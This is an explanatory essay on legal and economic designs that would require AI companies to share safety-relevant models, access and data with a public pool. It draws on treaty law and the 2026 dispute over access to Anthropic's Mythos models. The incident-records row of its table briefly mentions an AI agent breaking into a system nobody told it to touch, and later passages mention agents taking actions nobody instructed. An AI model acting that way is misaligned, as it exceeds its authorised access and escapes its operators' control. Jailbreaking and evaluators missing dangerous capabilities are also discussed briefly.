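# Requiring private companies to share safety-relevant AI models and data with a public pool

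## What a pool obligation is, and why a treaty does not bind a company by itself

A pool obligation requires a company to contribute something it controls, such as data or access to an AI model, to a shared supply that a public or international body distributes under stated rules. Suppose a company has a model that finds software flaws, and a hospital network in another country wants to run it on its own systems so that its engineers can fix the flaws before criminals exploit them. If the company refuses, who could order it to give the network access?

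An international organisation generally could not order the company to share, because the company has never agreed to obey one. The hospitals' own government makes law for its territory, but the company's servers and staff may all be elsewhere. That leaves the company's home state, meaning the state whose law governs the company where it is established. It could order the company to share, or forbid it to serve foreigners at all. In June 2026 Washington cut off every foreign country from the most powerful models of Anthropic, the American developer of Claude Mythos, for two weeks, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026).

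### The pool and the people around it

A pool can hold model access, computing capacity, data or money. The manager applies the allocation rules, the supplier is the company that contributes, and the beneficiary is whoever draws on the pool, in this case the hospital network. The arrangement is a pool because the manager decides who has priority. A company that gives free access to fifty hospitals it has picked has not created a pool, because it still chooses the recipients and can change its mind next year.

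One design for a manager is the "Frontier AI Collaborative", which *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed as an international public-private partnership to spread access to the most advanced systems. Ho and colleagues compared it to Gavi, the partnership that buys vaccines for poorer countries, and to the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The main difficulty they saw is that a system useful to defenders may be equally useful to attackers, so the Collaborative might not be able to distribute it widely. They also proposed an AI Safety Project, which would give researchers computing power and models for work on reducing AI risks, but warned that it could struggle to get adequate access to the models. Any manager without a legal claim on a supplier has the same problem and may have nothing to share under its rules.

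The economic case for requiring companies to share, rather than relying on goodwill, rests on the idea of a public good, which everyone can use without leaving less for others. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little AI safety because the developer bears the costs while everyone benefits, and each developer can wait for the others to pay. The argument is sound, but much of what would go into a pool is not a public good in this sense. Knowledge of how to repair a flaw comes close, but an hour of a large model's running time does not, because two users cannot have the same hour and the company can cut off anyone's access. A pool that provides access to models therefore needs rules about who gets how much, while a pool of published findings does not.

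### What counts as safety-relevant

A workable test is whether people outside the company need the material to prevent or limit harm and cannot readily produce it themselves. Five kinds of material meet this test, and each has different obstacles to sharing.

| Kind | Example | Obstacle to sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted model for defenders | The flaw-finding model that the hospitals want | It takes up computing capacity, and the same search helps an attacker |
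| Access for evaluators | A testing institute queries a model with its safeguards off, to learn what it can do | The tests expose an unreleased product and its weak points |
| Incident records | A developer's account of an AI agent that broke into a system nobody told it to touch | Disclosure embarrasses the company and may bring lawsuits |
| Attack indicators | Internet addresses and file fingerprints of a group that uses a model to write malicious code | The list loses its value once the attackers see it |
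| Evaluation results | A finding that a model can break into a test network without human help | Publication shows rivals and attackers what the model can do |

Most of these need no copy of the model. The hospitals could manage with hosted access, sending their software to the developer's servers and receiving the results. The company would keep the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Sharing incident records requires even less of a supplier, but recent federal initiatives in the United States have only requested it. *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, describes ten voluntary practices that three US agencies published on 16 October 2026 for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. The practices cover reporting. A week earlier, the White House had called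 on AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately, but this was not a legal requirement either.

### Why a treaty stops at the state

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a 1969 treaty in force since 1980, sets out the rules for treaties between states. It defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Its basic rule, in Article 26, is that a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith.

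Articles 34 to 36 of the text that the United Nations (1980) published in its Treaty Series cover only states that are not parties to a treaty. Under article 34, a treaty cannot create obligations or rights for such a third state without its consent. Under article 35, an obligation binds a third state only if the parties intend to create it and the third state accepts it expressly and in writing. For rights, article 36 presumes the third state's assent until there is some sign to the contrary. A treaty could therefore give a state that stayed outside it a right to draw on a pool without any reply from that state, but it could not oblige the state to supply the pool on the basis of silence.

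Articles 34 to 36 concern states, and a companion text, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986, reproduced by the Centre for International Law), adds international organisations. Neither covers treaties with companies. A company can sign other agreements with an international body. In October 2026, Microsoft signed a framework cooperation agreement on human rights and AI with the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states that is separate from the European Union (Council of Europe, 2026). Signing this agreement does not make Microsoft a party to the Council's treaties.

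Discussions of "outside" companies often run together two situations that the law treats very differently.

If a company is based in a state that has joined the treaty, the treaty binds the state, which must then take whatever domestic steps are needed to comply, such as passing a law, attaching a condition to a licence, or buying the access and donating it. Under article 27 of the Vienna Convention, the state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure to comply. If the state does nothing, the other parties have a complaint against it, but the company has not breached the treaty. Courts in some countries, however, apply a ratified treaty directly, without a further statute, when its wording is precise enough. Wording that requires each party to adopt suitable measures is rarely precise enough.

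In the other case, the company is based in a state that has not joined the treaty. That state has no obligations under the treaty and may even prohibit the company from contributing. The parties still control their own markets, and they can demand a contribution from any company that wants to sell there, wherever it is based. This gives them leverage, but only while the company values access to those markets more than it objects to contributing. It also doesn't resolve the conflict when a party orders the company to contribute and its home state orders it not to.

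International law rarely imposes duties directly on companies, because the states that negotiate treaties like to choose how to regulate their own firms, and no general international court hears claims against a company. The nearest thing to an exception that resembles a pool is the 1992 Fund Convention, which set up an international fund to compensate for oil tanker spills. Anyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in one year must contribute to the fund. This is a pool obligation in money, since the treaty identifies the private payer and the fund bills the company. But member states still have to report who received the oil and make sure that the receivers pay, if necessary with penalties under national law, and oil that arrives in a non-member state creates no debt.

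### The chain from treaty to company

Five things must be in place before an international duty binds a company: an international text, a state act or contract that gives it effect, a duty that specifies who must do what, a supervisor, and a remedy if the company fails to comply. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is an example from ordinary regulation, though it does not create a pool.

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius. Article 3 requires each party to address the risks that arise from private actors' AI activities, and to declare how it will do so. A party may apply the convention's principles to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". The European Commission (2025) pointed out this choice when it proposed how the EU should use it. The EU made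 its choice in a declaration of 15 May 2026, which appears in the Dutch government's Treaty Database under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU undertook to apply the principles through its AI Act to private actors that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU.

Only the AI Act places duties directly on companies. For instance, developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models (the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems) must report serious incidents. The European Commission supervises these developers and can fine them. An American developer that sells in Europe has these duties because of the Act, and would have them even without the convention.

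Other signatories have used the same article differently. According to the Treaty Database, Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private actors, while Ukraine chose other measures without specifying them. Companies in the two countries could therefore have quite different duties under the same treaty.

For the hospital network, the same chain would begin with a treaty in which states promise to secure defensive access for one another's hospitals. A statute in the company's home state, or a contract between the company and the pool's manager, would then have to fix a quantity, such as a number of hours of hosted access a month. Someone would have to be able to check the hours, and a regulator or arbitrator would need the power to impose a fine or award damages for a shortfall. The treaty's promise alone would give the hospitals no claim against the company.

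### What existing AI treaties require

The Council of Europe's convention does not contain even the promise, and it is not yet in force. The Council of Europe (2026), which describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, counted 21 signatories on 15 June 2026. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council member states. As of 23 October 2026, the Treaty Database showed only the European Union's ratification, which the Council of Europe (2026) had announced in May. That ratification does not count towards the three. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified, so the large American developers are currently based in a state that has not joined.

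Even if the treaty received its missing ratifications, companies would owe nothing to a pool, because the operative articles address "each Party" or "the Parties". The closest provision to sharing is article 25, under which parties exchange relevant information, "as appropriate", about AI with significant effects on human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This includes risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector, so a government could pass on what it knows about a developer's incident, but it would first have to get the information from the developer under its own law. Article 16 calls for measures under which risks are documented and, where appropriate, systems are tested before first use, but it doesn't mention giving the results to an international pool. The parties settle disputes with each other through negotiation or other peaceful means.

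The convention's exclusions matter as much for the hospital case. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet available for use. A powerful flaw-finding model that a developer is holding back could fall under any of these exclusions.

The drafters of the Council of Europe's AI convention chose to regulate companies only indirectly. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the successive drafts and concludes that this final decision lowered the protection the treaty offers. She also reports the preparatory study's reasons for a framework convention, a type of treaty that sets broad principles and leaves states wide discretion: detailed duties might be premature, states would join more willingly, and rigid rules could obstruct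 innovation. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Council's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the text did not cover public and private actors equally.

Much more ambitious proposals take the same indirect form. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a proposal with no legal force that would ban AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computation. Its article on benefits would commit states to collaborate in good faith so that the gains from safe AI reach the whole world, but it does not set a share or name a supplier. The draft goes further on dangers. It would require civilian developers to share evidence of dangerous capabilities, but through a channel that each state undertakes to set up.

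On 23 October 2026, the Council of Europe's convention contained no pool obligation and was not in force. No other AI instrument is known to create such an obligation in full. The AI Act is in force and binds companies, but it opens models and documents to regulators for supervision rather than supplying a pool that hospitals can draw on.

### Five routes to a duty

There are five ways to make a duty in an international text apply to a company. The company can make a pledge, a voluntary public promise that it can often withdraw. It can sign a contract and accept the duty in return for something it needs, which is how the World Health Organization's members hope to secure their target of 20 per cent of pandemic vaccine production. A legislature can pass a statute that binds every company of a certain kind, whether or not it agrees. A government can attach a condition to a permission, such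 as a licence or entry to its market, and the company can then avoid the duty only by going without the permission. Finally, a government can use compulsion and order a particular company to supply, usually in an emergency or because the company dominates its market.

For the hospital network, which government has to act depends on the route. A pledge or a contract may need no government action, provided the company's home state permits the export. The hospitals' own government can set a condition on entry to its market. A statute or an emergency order that reaches the servers will normally have to come from the state where the company and its servers are.

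## How companies and their home government decided who got restricted models in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos models are the best-documented case of voluntary supply. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic chose who could use them, the US government temporarily cut off all foreigners, and the European Union spent months negotiating for access that Anthropic had offered but was not obliged to give.

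### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and it wanted to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners for the access programme, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Most of the early participants were American, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, though the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, could also try the model.

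Participants accessed a hosted model through Anthropic or a cloud provider, so the weights stayed with the company. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the initial preview, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word). Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

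Participants could use the model only for defence. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, Anthropic later allowed them to share their findings with outsiders, including regulators, open-source maintainers and the media. A hospital network outside the programme benefits when a participant finds a flaw in software the hospitals also use and the maintainer fixes it. But the network still can't search its own unique systems with the model.

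Anthropic, the supplier, picked Glasswing's recipients, so Glasswing was not a pool. But Anthropic suggested that in the medium term an independent third-party body "might be the ideal home" for the work. That body would be a pool manager if it could also decide who gets access.

### The case for a short list

Anthropic justified restricting Mythos Preview by pointing to the thousands of software flaws it had found that the developers did not know about. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another flaw was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Anyone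 with unrestricted access to the model could have run the same searches and attacked before the maintainers fixed the flaws.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits commercially from a reputation for powerful models. But the maintainers of all three programs have released fixes, so the flaws were evidently real.

By June there was another reason for caution about admitting more participants. Those already admitted had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that checking, disclosing and repairing them had become the bottleneck. More participants would add to the maintainers' backlog. This is a weaker reason to exclude a hospital that wants to find and fix flaws in its own systems, since its own engineers would do most of the repairs.

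The head start was also temporary. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. But after its June expansion added about 150 organisations, only about 200 had access, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

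The new participants were based in more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic said a successful attack on any participant's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Selecting participants on this basis favours the suppliers of widely used software over those who depend on it. A regional hospital network probably would not qualify, though a maker of hospital software might. Anthropic declined to name the new participants, so outsiders could not check how it had applied the criteria.

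### Europe asks for access

European politicians objected to being left out. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission's Executive Vice-President, Henna Virkkunen. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that they considered the EU's cybersecurity rules unprepared for the new hacking tools and wanted access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. Anthropic's American rival OpenAI offered the EU its own cyber model the same month.

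Anthropic and the Commission met in San Francisco on 29 May. On 1 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Glasswing as the first EU agency with access to Mythos. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that ENISA and NATO already had access.

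Anthropic had offered ENISA access, but an official at the agency confirmed that it did not have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards. heise online reported that it was unclear how far Anthropic's own access to EU systems would extend when European bodies used the model. Any public body that uses a hosted model faces this problem, because it may have to send its most sensitive code to a foreign company's servers.

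### The export-control directive

While those talks went on, Anthropic released two new versions on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had safeguards that blocked dangerous uses and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to Glasswing participants, the US government and approved biology researchers, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

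Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic a directive under its export controls, which are laws restricting what may go to foreign countries or people. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic nevertheless disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, saying that this was the only way to be sure of complying. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality.

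The government feared that users could get round the safeguards, a practice known as jailbreaking. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of one narrow technique. The technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that the government's standard would halt nearly all new releases if applied industry-wide. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts.

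The government had not published its evidence, so outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same day, and no promise it had made to foreign participants could have legally exempted it.

Access returned in stages, starting with Americans. On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to resume supplying Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Fortune, 2026). The group numbered around 100 organisations, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide.

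Techzine reported that Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations. On 1 July, the Commission said that ENISA still did not have access. Lifting the export controls had removed a legal obstacle to supplying Europe but did not require anyone to do so.

To get its models back online, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and promised designated government partners expanded early access to future models (Quartz, 2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so a home state can evidently limit the supply of models by request as well as by order.

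### ENISA gets a model, and applications open

ENISA received Mythos 5 in September. On 10 September, more than three months after Anthropic's offer, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the agency was testing it. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), carrying Bloomberg's report, attributes the delay to wrangling over the type and scope of access, which the White House's restrictions then complicated. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, a newer version that existed by then. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original model, did not get it either, according to a person familiar with the matter.

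OpenAI gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its models faster than Anthropic did. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. ENISA also had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release on 3 September. The two companies faced the same European institutions but behaved quite differently, as one would expect when neither has a duty to supply its models.

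It is hard to say how much pressure from the EU contributed to the agreement with Anthropic. In August, the Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of the most capable general-purpose models took effect, and the Commission said it would seek access to models if necessary. It has not said whether this led to the agreement.

Even if ENISA had fully succeeded, only one agency would have received a model, for testing. European hospitals would have benefited from any warnings the agency issued, but would not have gained the right to run the model. The Commission and ENISA are working on a broader European blueprint for structured access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform that Techzine says should be ready by the end of 2026. The blueprint could supply the allocation rules and security arrangements that a pool needs, but the pool would still need companies to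 contribute the models.

Anthropic has meanwhile replaced much of its hand-picked list with an application process. On 6 October, it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security professionals advanced capabilities with fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Intended users | Limit on approved users | Target time for a decision |
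|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and individual researchers | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Teams that test critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

The hospital network no longer needs an invitation, and Defense Access is meant to suit most operators of critical infrastructure. It would still have to verify its identity, describe its security work and meet requirements such as multi-factor authentication. The price has also dropped. By 17 November, vetted organisations could use a newer model, Mythos 5.2, from $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. These prices are about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April.

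The programme has stated rules, as a pool would, but Anthropic writes them, applies them and can change them. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, so the government now has a say in individual admissions without issuing a directive. An applicant whom Anthropic refuses can reapply after seven days. In a pool, an independent manager could admit that applicant over the supplier's objection.

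### Promises to open models to inspection

Companies also made broader promises in 2026 about letting outsiders examine their models. The promises differ mainly in who gets to see the results.

In June, a White House executive order set up a voluntary framework for AI companies to share their most advanced models with the US government before public release. After the export-control dispute, Anthropic promised closer collaboration with the US government on pre-release testing, information sharing and research. Under both arrangements, what officials learn goes to one government. That government could pass warnings on to hospitals or allied states, but a company's promise of early access does not require it to.

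In September, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to accepting embedded outside evaluators, independent examiners who work inside a company and can see more than it would publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Both companies made their promises to the public at large. Evaluators with real independence could produce findings worth pooling, but only if the terms of their work let them share those findings, which a promise to admit them does not guarantee.

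On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor can usefully check whether a company follows its own rules, but this gives the hospitals neither a model nor data. The Accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026), and Trump called it "morally binding".

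None of these promises supplies a shared pool. The White House order and Anthropic's follow-up come closest to regular supply, but they supply only the company's home government, which has just shown that it may deny foreigners access.

### When a pledge becomes enforceable

In the United States, where these developers are based, a public promise can have legal consequences in three main ways, each of which protects different people.

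A contract is the most reliable way to hold a company to its promise. Under American law, a promise generally becomes binding when the other side gives or promises something in return, such as payment. A hospital network that joins Anthropic's programme and accepts its terms can enforce whatever those terms guarantee. That may not be much, because the programme's rules let Anthropic narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. A contract also helps only its parties and those it was meant to benefit, so an organisation that never got into Glasswing could not sue over the $100 million in credits. Anthropic promised "up to" that amount, so it could spend far less and still keep its promise.

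Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, a US court may enforce a company's promise even if the recipient paid nothing for it. The court may do this if the company should reasonably have expected the recipient to act on the promise, the recipient did so, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. Suppose a developer promises the hospital network in writing a year of free access, and the network cancels its contract with a security firm as a result. If the developer then withdraws, the network has an argument, though the court might award only the cost of hiring another firm. The network would have a much weaker argument if it had relied on a general announcement about helping defenders, because such an announcement specifies neither a recipient nor an amount.

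Under consumer-protection law, a regulator can act even if nobody has a contract. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, which are broadly claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A developer that advertised independent evaluation while secretly refusing to admit evaluators would be at risk. Similarly, under EU law, a company that says it is bound by a code of conduct can be found to mislead consumers if it breaks a commitment in the code, provided the commitment is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their pledges vague. The usual remedy under these laws is an order to stop misleading people, and a company can comply by dropping the claim, without sharing any models or data with a pool.

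The easiest way out of a pledge is therefore to withdraw from it openly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic needed no one's consent to publish the new version. Any supplier to a voluntary pool might give the same reason for withdrawing, since a company that keeps a burdensome promise alone may lose ground to rivals that never made it.

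Announcing a change does not always release a company from its earlier promises. In 2004, the FTC settled a case against Gateway Learning, an education company that had promised not to share customers' personal information and later applied a looser policy to information it had already collected, which customers could not take back. A hospital network that sent its code to a developer under a promise of confidentiality might have a comparable complaint if the developer later changed its policy. But that complaint would be about the use of its code, and winning would not entitle the network to keep using the model. For that, it would need a contract with a fixed term and a notice period, and even such a contract would normally have to give way to another federal directive.

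## What a company would owe in access, capacity, data or money

A contract or statute that guaranteed the hospital network the use of a model would have to state which model and how much use. Such terms are easy to set for vaccines, because a factory produces a number of doses, every dose of a given vaccine does the same job, and a health ministry keeps whatever it receives. World Health Organization members therefore all know what the percentage refers to when they negotiate over a percentage of vaccine production.

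AI companies have no unit of output equivalent to a dose. Once a company has trained a model, it can copy the weights for little more than the cost of storing a large file, so handing over a share of the copies would be no burden, but it might not help either. Running the model does cost money, because each request occupies scarce, expensive chips. Companies meter this use in tokens. "Output" could therefore mean copies, tokens, hours of chip time or revenue, and the burden of giving up 2 per cent would vary greatly depending on which was meant.

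A copy of the weights gives the recipient the most control, but the company cannot take it back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models that anyone can download, points out that others can retrain such a model to get round its safeguards. The recipient also needs chips to run the model. The United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). A hospital network elsewhere might receive the weights of a large model but lack the chips to run it.

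A hospital with hosted access doesn't need its own chips to run the model, and the company can watch for misuse and cut off an attacker. But the company can cut off the hospital just as easily, and so can the company's government, as happened to Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a possible compromise in which the United States and its allies would jointly train a model. Users in member countries could reach it directly through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a hosted model. Alternatively, the partnership could transfer the model to a licensed entity in each country, which would serve local users. A foreign government would find it harder to switch off a local host, but each host would hold the model's weights, so adding hosts would create more places from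 which someone could steal them.

### Six units for the duty

A pool obligation could use any of six units, or several together.

| Unit | What is measured | Who gains most | How a company could comply in form only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of capacity or tokens | Chip time reserved, or tokens served to the pool | Organisations with staff who can use the model | Supply an old or slow model |
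| Equal timing | Days between the first customer's access and the pool's | Defenders racing to fix flaws before attackers find them | Open on the same day with a tiny usage limit |
| Number of vetted users | Working accounts | Organisations too small to negotiate alone | Open the accounts but block most security work |
| Deeper access for evaluators | Functions, documents and working days | The public, through more reliable warnings | Give full access for three days |
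| Defined data records | Complete records filed by a deadline | Other developers and defenders | File vague records, or bury the useful ones among thousands |
| Share of revenue | Money paid | Whoever the pool decides to fund | Book the revenue in a company outside the duty |

A duty to share a percentage of tokens doesn't specify how good the model must be. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the US government could share AI with other states, suggests that the government could keep a technological edge by offering models one to three generations old, restricting their answers, slowing them down or limiting how many copies run at once. These are sensible precautions for a government, but a reluctant company could use them to provide a worse service while still meeting its percentage. The duty could prevent most of this by requiring the best model the company sells to anyone for the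 same kind of work, at the speed its paying customers get.

The drafters would also have to choose whether to set the duty in tokens or dollars. Anthropic's price for its Mythos models fell by about two-thirds between April and November 2026. By November, a fixed dollar amount of access at list price would have supplied about three times as many tokens, while a fixed number of tokens would have been worth about a third as much. A percentage of all tokens served would avoid the choice and grow with the business, but the company could fill the quota with its cheapest model unless the duty named the model.

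Equal timing matters most for models that find software flaws, because the defenders' advantage is temporary. ENISA waited more than three months for access Anthropic had offered, and a deadline would have made that delay a breach. But a timing rule gives the pool no access if the company keeps the model to itself.

A duty defined by the number of users guarantees access but not any amount of use, which is the opposite weakness to a duty defined by tokens. Hospitals could all have accounts and still find that the model refuses to examine their software. Some refusals are justified because an attacker would make the same request, so the duty has to list the tasks that approved users may perform.

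Money is the most flexible contribution. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) points out that recipients can spend it on things other than AI and may value it more than a gift of computing. The hospitals might well improve their security more by hiring engineers. But money cannot buy access to a model that the company will not sell or that its home state will not let it export.

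Revenue is also a better base than profit. Dennis and colleagues describe the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal under which AI companies would commit in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a tangible fraction of the world's economic output. Companies may sign more readily while such profits are remote, but a pool that relied on the clause might receive nothing for many years. A company running at a loss would owe nothing, however widely people used its models.

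The most useful duty for the hospital network would combine a percentage of tokens with equal timing and let the pool's manager decide who qualifies.

### Levels of access for evaluators

Evaluators need less capacity than hospitals, but they need to examine the model more closely. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes three things that "access" can cover: the model itself, information about it, and time.

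With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the reasoning that the model writes out first. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. White-box access opens all of the internals and lets evaluators train the model further. Charnock and colleagues combine these with information and suggest when each level might be suitable:

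| Level | Model access | Information | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

How far a reassuring result can be trusted depends on how much access the evaluator had. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to break into a test network and the model fails. It may lack the ability, or its safeguards may have stopped it from trying. Testing a version without refusals or reading the model's reasoning helps the evaluator tell which. Further training can bring out abilities that ordinary requests don't reveal. An evaluator with access only to the public product may therefore report that a dangerous model is safe.

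Of the three, time is the easiest for a company to restrict. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests AI models, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other evaluations have lasted more than 20 working days, long enough to design new tests and repeat those with surprising results. If a duty specified only white-box access, a company could meet it by granting full access a few days before launch. The same version also needs to remain available after the evaluation, or nobody can check the results.

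Deeper access has its own risks. The probabilities that a model gives for each token can reveal its size and design, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything a visitor does, and reading rooms for confidential documents. Their case is convincing for a few professional evaluators whom the company can supervise, but not for thousands of pool users. Hospitals looking for flaws in their own software do not need the model's internals anyway.

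### What a 2 per cent set-aside would cost

Suppose a developer serves 10 trillion tokens a day at an average price of $5 per million, earning $50 million a day. A 2 per cent set-aside would be 200 billion tokens a day, worth $1 million at that price. If a thorough search of one hospital network's software took 2 billion tokens, the set-aside would cover 100 networks a day.

The developer donates half of the tokens and sells the other half to the pool at 40 per cent of the list price. It forgoes $500,000 a day on the donated half and $300,000 a day on the other half, for which the pool pays $200,000 instead of $500,000. The total is $800,000 a day, or $292 million a year, which is 1.6 per cent of the developer's revenue.

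This figure assumes that the developer could have sold all those tokens at list price. At three in the morning, some of its chips may be idle. Serving the pool then adds only electricity and other running costs, provided the pool's users would not otherwise have paid for access. At the busiest time of day, serving the pool displaces customers, some of whom might have paid extra for priority. The table assumes a running cost of $0.50 per million tokens on idle chips and a priority price of $8 per million at the peak.

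| When the developer serves the 200 billion tokens | Cost or lost sales | Payment from the pool | Net cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them would have sold at list price | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| The chips would have been idle | $100,000 | $200,000 | None: it gains $100,000 |
| Customers would have paid the priority price | $1,600,000 | $200,000 | $1,400,000 |

Serving the pool at peak times can cost the developer even more if it has to buy chips to keep its promise, or if the customers it turns away switch permanently to a competitor. Demand from the pool may also be concentrated in a few hours. If all the hospitals ran their searches in the same six hours, they would need 8 per cent of the developer's output during those hours, assuming it serves tokens at a steady rate.

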